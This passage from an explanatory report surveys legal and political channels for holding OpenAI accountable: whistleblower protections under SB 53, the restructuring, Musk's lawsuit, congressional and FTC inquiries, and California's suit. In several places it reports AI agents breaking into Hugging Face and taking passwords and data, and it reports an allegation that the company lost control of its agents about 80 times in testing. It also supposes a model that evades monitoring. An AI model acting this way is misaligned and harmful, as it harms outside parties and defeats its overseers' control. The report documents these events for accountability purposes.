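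OpenAI may have had innocent reasons for not giving details, since employers often keep such matters private and a full account might reveal the secrets it was protecting. But a company with a weak case would also have reason to stay silent. The former employees, in turn, have an interest in describing themselves as punished for caring about safety. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, while people still at OpenAI said nothing. But those outsiders had not seen the evidence from the investigation.

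The SSC could examine that evidence, but at least one director may be a witness. Balesni says he developed his proposal in discussion with board members and senior executives, and told the Journal he had discussed it with one director. The three also mention rumours about a shared "board-level memo", which they say OpenAI never raised with them. A director who had encouraged Balesni's work would need to stay out of any review of his dismissal.

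The employees worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but METR was among the four assessors the company announced in November. The letter may have made it harder for OpenAI to leave METR out, although the company was already finalising contracts with assessors when it replied. The damage to open discussion is harder to measure, but Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations.

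OpenAI had dismissed safety staff over alleged leaks before. In April 2024, it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, though it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

### Would SB 53 protect them?

SB 53 probably covers part of what the three did. The table separates their warnings inside OpenAI from their contact with outside researchers.

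| What SB 53 requires | Warnings to OpenAI's managers | Contact with METR and Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| The employee must work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Very likely for Korbak and Balesni; arguable for Wang | The same |
| The employee must report to someone on the legal list | Yes, if the manager had authority over them or could fix the problem | No |
| The report must concern a breach of SB 53 or a specific catastrophic danger | Arguable | Arguable |
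| The report must have contributed to the dismissal | Korbak believes it did; OpenAI denies it | Korbak says OpenAI told him so |

Korbak and Balesni's best evidence therefore concerns their communication with outside organisations, which they say OpenAI objected to. SB 53 protects this conduct least. Talking to METR is not a protected disclosure, even when it is part of an employee's job, because METR is neither a public authority nor the employee's superior. California's attorney general would have been a covered recipient for the same concerns.

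They would also have to show that they reported a specific danger. A general warning that future models may become hard to monitor might not be enough, but they would have a much better chance if they had warned that a particular model had learned to evade monitoring and could now attack power stations. They might also have a claim if they had told managers that OpenAI was breaking its published safety framework, because breaking it can violate SB 53.

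The burden of proof would help whistleblowers. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Suppose a judge thought it 60% likely that OpenAI would have fired Korbak for using Signal even if he had never raised a concern. That would meet the usual civil standard, but not this one, which requires a high probability. OpenAI would also have to produce the details it has kept private.

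None of the three fired employees appears to have sued by December 2026. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman to ask what the employees had shared and why it justified firing them, requesting answers by 13 November. It is unclear whether OpenAI replied.

### What outside critics have achieved

OpenAI's critics had their greatest success in the fight over its restructuring. Not For Private Gain's comparison of the company's first plan with the final terms shows that the charity regained some control, and that OpenAI accepted a majority of independent directors and a commitment to its Charter. The charity's stake also grew, from a rumoured 9–19% to 26%. But critics did not win back the charity's right to govern AGI or its claim to all profits above the old caps.

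The critics could not have forced these changes themselves. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta attributed the concessions to an 18-month investigation and extensive negotiations. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had listened to civic leaders as well as the attorneys general. Most likely, the critics supplied arguments and public attention, and the attorneys general supplied the threat of a lawsuit.

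Critics had much less success when the attorneys general disagreed with them. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the advocacy group Public Citizen urged both officials to reject a plan to give the charity a $100 billion stake in the for-profit company. The officials approved a similar arrangement that gave the charity a larger stake. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to revisit his agreement because of evidence from Musk's trial, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). He does not appear to have reopened it. He sued OpenAI six months after the request, but over the Hugging Face break-in, which had not happened when the coalition wrote.

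The *OpenAI Report Card*, which assesses the company one year after the agreement, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for control by the charity but not their intent. It also criticizes OpenAI for dropping the word "safety" from its mission statement and dissolving four safety teams in about two years. Dissolving a team does not prove that its work stopped, since OpenAI said in 2024 that it was spreading one of the teams across its other research. Critics had also long asked for more directors who serve only on the Foundation's board, but the agreement's deadline explains Paul Christiano's appointment better than their criticism does.

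Small organisations that criticise AI developers can face burdensome legal demands. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the nonprofit Encode, accused OpenAI of intimidation in October 2025. Encode had worked on SB 53, and OpenAI had subpoenaed it in the Musk case. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. That was a legitimate question for its defence, but a subpoena is a much greater burden for an organisation with three employees than for a company with hundreds of lawyers.

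In the summer of 2026, employees of the leading AI developers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Wang wrote that they were asking the US government to pace AI development. She put the number of signatories at nearly 1,400, which she guessed was 8–10% of all employees at such companies. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 signatories worked at OpenAI. Many of the signatories own shares that could lose value if development slowed, so their signatures are better evidence of sincere concern than a competitor's would be.

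In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed pacing, and Altman agreed with him. The petition had supplied the term and shown that many of their own employees supported the policy. But METR's report on the Hugging Face agents had also appeared, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a widely read warning that AI could wipe out humanity. These events came too close together to tell which of them led to the endorsements. The signatories had asked for a government limit on the speed of development, but no government has since imposed one.

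### Who can sue over a mission

A member of the public who thinks OpenAI has betrayed its mission usually cannot sue the company. The mission is to benefit all of humanity, but courts do not let every beneficiary of such a broad purpose sue. The attorneys general can sue, as can a charity's own directors in California, but only a few others can, such as people whom California's attorney general authorizes. Donors generally lose control of a gift once they make it, unless they attached conditions or kept some right to enforce them.

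The attorneys general have considerable power over the OpenAI Foundation's directors. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if those directors failed to remove Group directors who undermined the mission, or if the Safety and Security Committee let OpenAI release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The attorneys general can also hire experts, at OpenAI's expense, to examine any deal that would reduce the Foundation's rights. They have no such power at Anthropic, Meta or Google, whose boards are not controlled by a charity.

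Stockholders need 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares to sue over its mission. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that stake is worth about $17 billion. Microsoft and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who owns about 3.5%, both hold enough shares to sue, but they have little financial reason to object if the company puts profit ahead of its mission. The Foundation also holds enough shares, but most of its directors sit on the Group's board and would be suing themselves.

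Listing makes it much easier for shareholders to bring a case, because $2 million of shares is then enough. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares, which a small charity or a group of committed investors could buy. The case would still be hard to win, because the law gives directors so much latitude.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. He wanted damages paid to OpenAI's charity and Altman removed from its board. OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit and that Musk was trying to damage a competitor of his own company, xAI.

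After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory verdict on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. He was right that the jury never decided whether anyone had betrayed the charity, so the verdict does not support his charge that they "stole" it.

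The trial may have done more for accountability than the verdict did. Musk's lawyers could compel testimony and documents, which produced the best public evidence on Altman's investments, his dismissal in 2023 and the SSC's two requests for delay. Before the jury retired, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition used this evidence in a letter to Bonta on 6 May, and a congressional committee used it in a letter to Altman two days later.

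This kind of disclosure depends on who happens to sue. Musk could afford a long lawsuit against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and he had a rival business to protect. A donor with a stronger claim but less money might never have reached trial.

### Congress and the federal agencies

On 8 May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing and for its documents on conflicts of interest since 2015. The committee's Republican chairman, James Comer, wanted to know about the audit committee that OpenAI's board had set up to review such conflicts, including Altman's. He set a deadline of 22 May.

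Comer cited a press report that Altman had proposed an OpenAI investment of about $500 million in the fusion company Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its earlier valuation, and raised the value of Altman's stake on paper from $1.7 billion to more than $11 billion. Some employees reportedly avoided an internal chat about the investment because they feared a court might one day read their messages. Comer also noted that Brockman holds a share of Altman's family fund, which could make it awkward for Brockman to question Altman's other deals.

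The committee can issue subpoenas, but Comer's letter was only a request, and it has no publicly known result. Letters from other members of Congress have had mixed success. In August, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a cybersecurity subcommittee jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing on the break-in, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their security failures.

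Both companies answered Casar, but the Office of Congressman Greg Casar (2026) called OpenAI's reply insufficient because the company had not released the agents' logs. In a second letter, Casar complained that OpenAI had not explained what happened to the passwords and data its models took. He could not force an answer, because members of the minority party in the House cannot issue subpoenas.

On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, served OpenAI and Anthropic with civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena that a federal court can enforce. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the FTC asked for documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. It is investigating whether the companies put consumers at risk, so it may learn a lot about failed safeguards without asking which directors knew about them.

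Ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. The SEC can demand that a company correct a misleading prospectus, and can sue if it does not. That gives the SEC considerable leverage just before a listing, when a company is eager to raise money. But its job is to make sure that investors know about conflicts of interest, and a company may keep a conflict that it has disclosed.

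### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026. Sources disagree on whether he served OpenAI with a subpoena that month or in October. He sued the company on 16 November, accusing it of answering the subpoena with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports. OpenAI said it had cooperated constructively and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major developer faces, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

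In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. The state wants the court to order safer practices, make OpenAI give up any profits from unlawful conduct, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

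The total penalty would depend far more on how the court counts violations than on the amount set for each one. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by the Foundation and one by the Group, the penalties would come to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million Californians whom OpenAI had misled, a single defendant would owe $2.5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost more than either penalty.

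Bonta sued under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance that apply to any company, rather than under the restructuring agreement or the directors' duty to put the mission first. He therefore does not have to prove what the directors knew or intended, but he could also win without a ruling on whether the SSC had done its job. He named no individual directors, though the state can add defendants later. In a separate lawsuit over ChatGPT's effects on users, the Florida Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable.

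Public authorities have conflicts of interest too. California attracted $366 billion of venture capital for AI in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI's agreement to stay in California was one of the concessions Bonta announced in 2025. His lawsuit shows that the state is willing to confront the company, but an attorney general whose state depends on two companies for so much revenue may hesitate to ask a court to halt their most profitable work.

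### The channels compared

| Channel | Who can use it | What it can compel | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's whistleblower rules | Safety employees of large AI developers | An internal process for reports; court remedies for retaliation | In force; no known ruling |
| EU reporting tool | Anyone with a work-related connection to a developer | Nothing directly; the AI Office can investigate | Open since November 2025; no publicly known result |
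| Press reports and open letters | Anyone, at some legal risk if the information is confidential | Nothing | OpenAI withdrew its exit agreements; Altman and Amodei endorsed pacing |
| Lawsuit over a charity's mission | Attorneys general, directors and a few others | Testimony, damages, removal of directors | Musk's claims dismissed as too late; he plans to appeal |
| Lawsuit over a PBC's balance of profit and mission | Stockholders with 2% of the shares, or $2 million of shares if the company is listed | A court order to the directors | No known case against an AI developer |
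| Restructuring agreements | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | Meetings, advance notice, compliance through the courts | The charity kept control; no known lawsuit to enforce the terms |
| State consumer and nuisance laws | State attorneys general | Documents, penalties, changes in conduct | California's case is pending; at least eight states are suing over ChatGPT |
| Congressional inquiry | Committees; other members can only ask | Documents and testimony, if a committee issues a subpoena | Partial answers to Casar; no known result from Comer's request |
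| FTC investigation | The FTC | Documents and testimony; court orders | Demands served in October |
| SEC review | The SEC; anyone can send it a complaint | Corrected disclosures, penalties | No announced action on the states' letter or the 2024 complaint |
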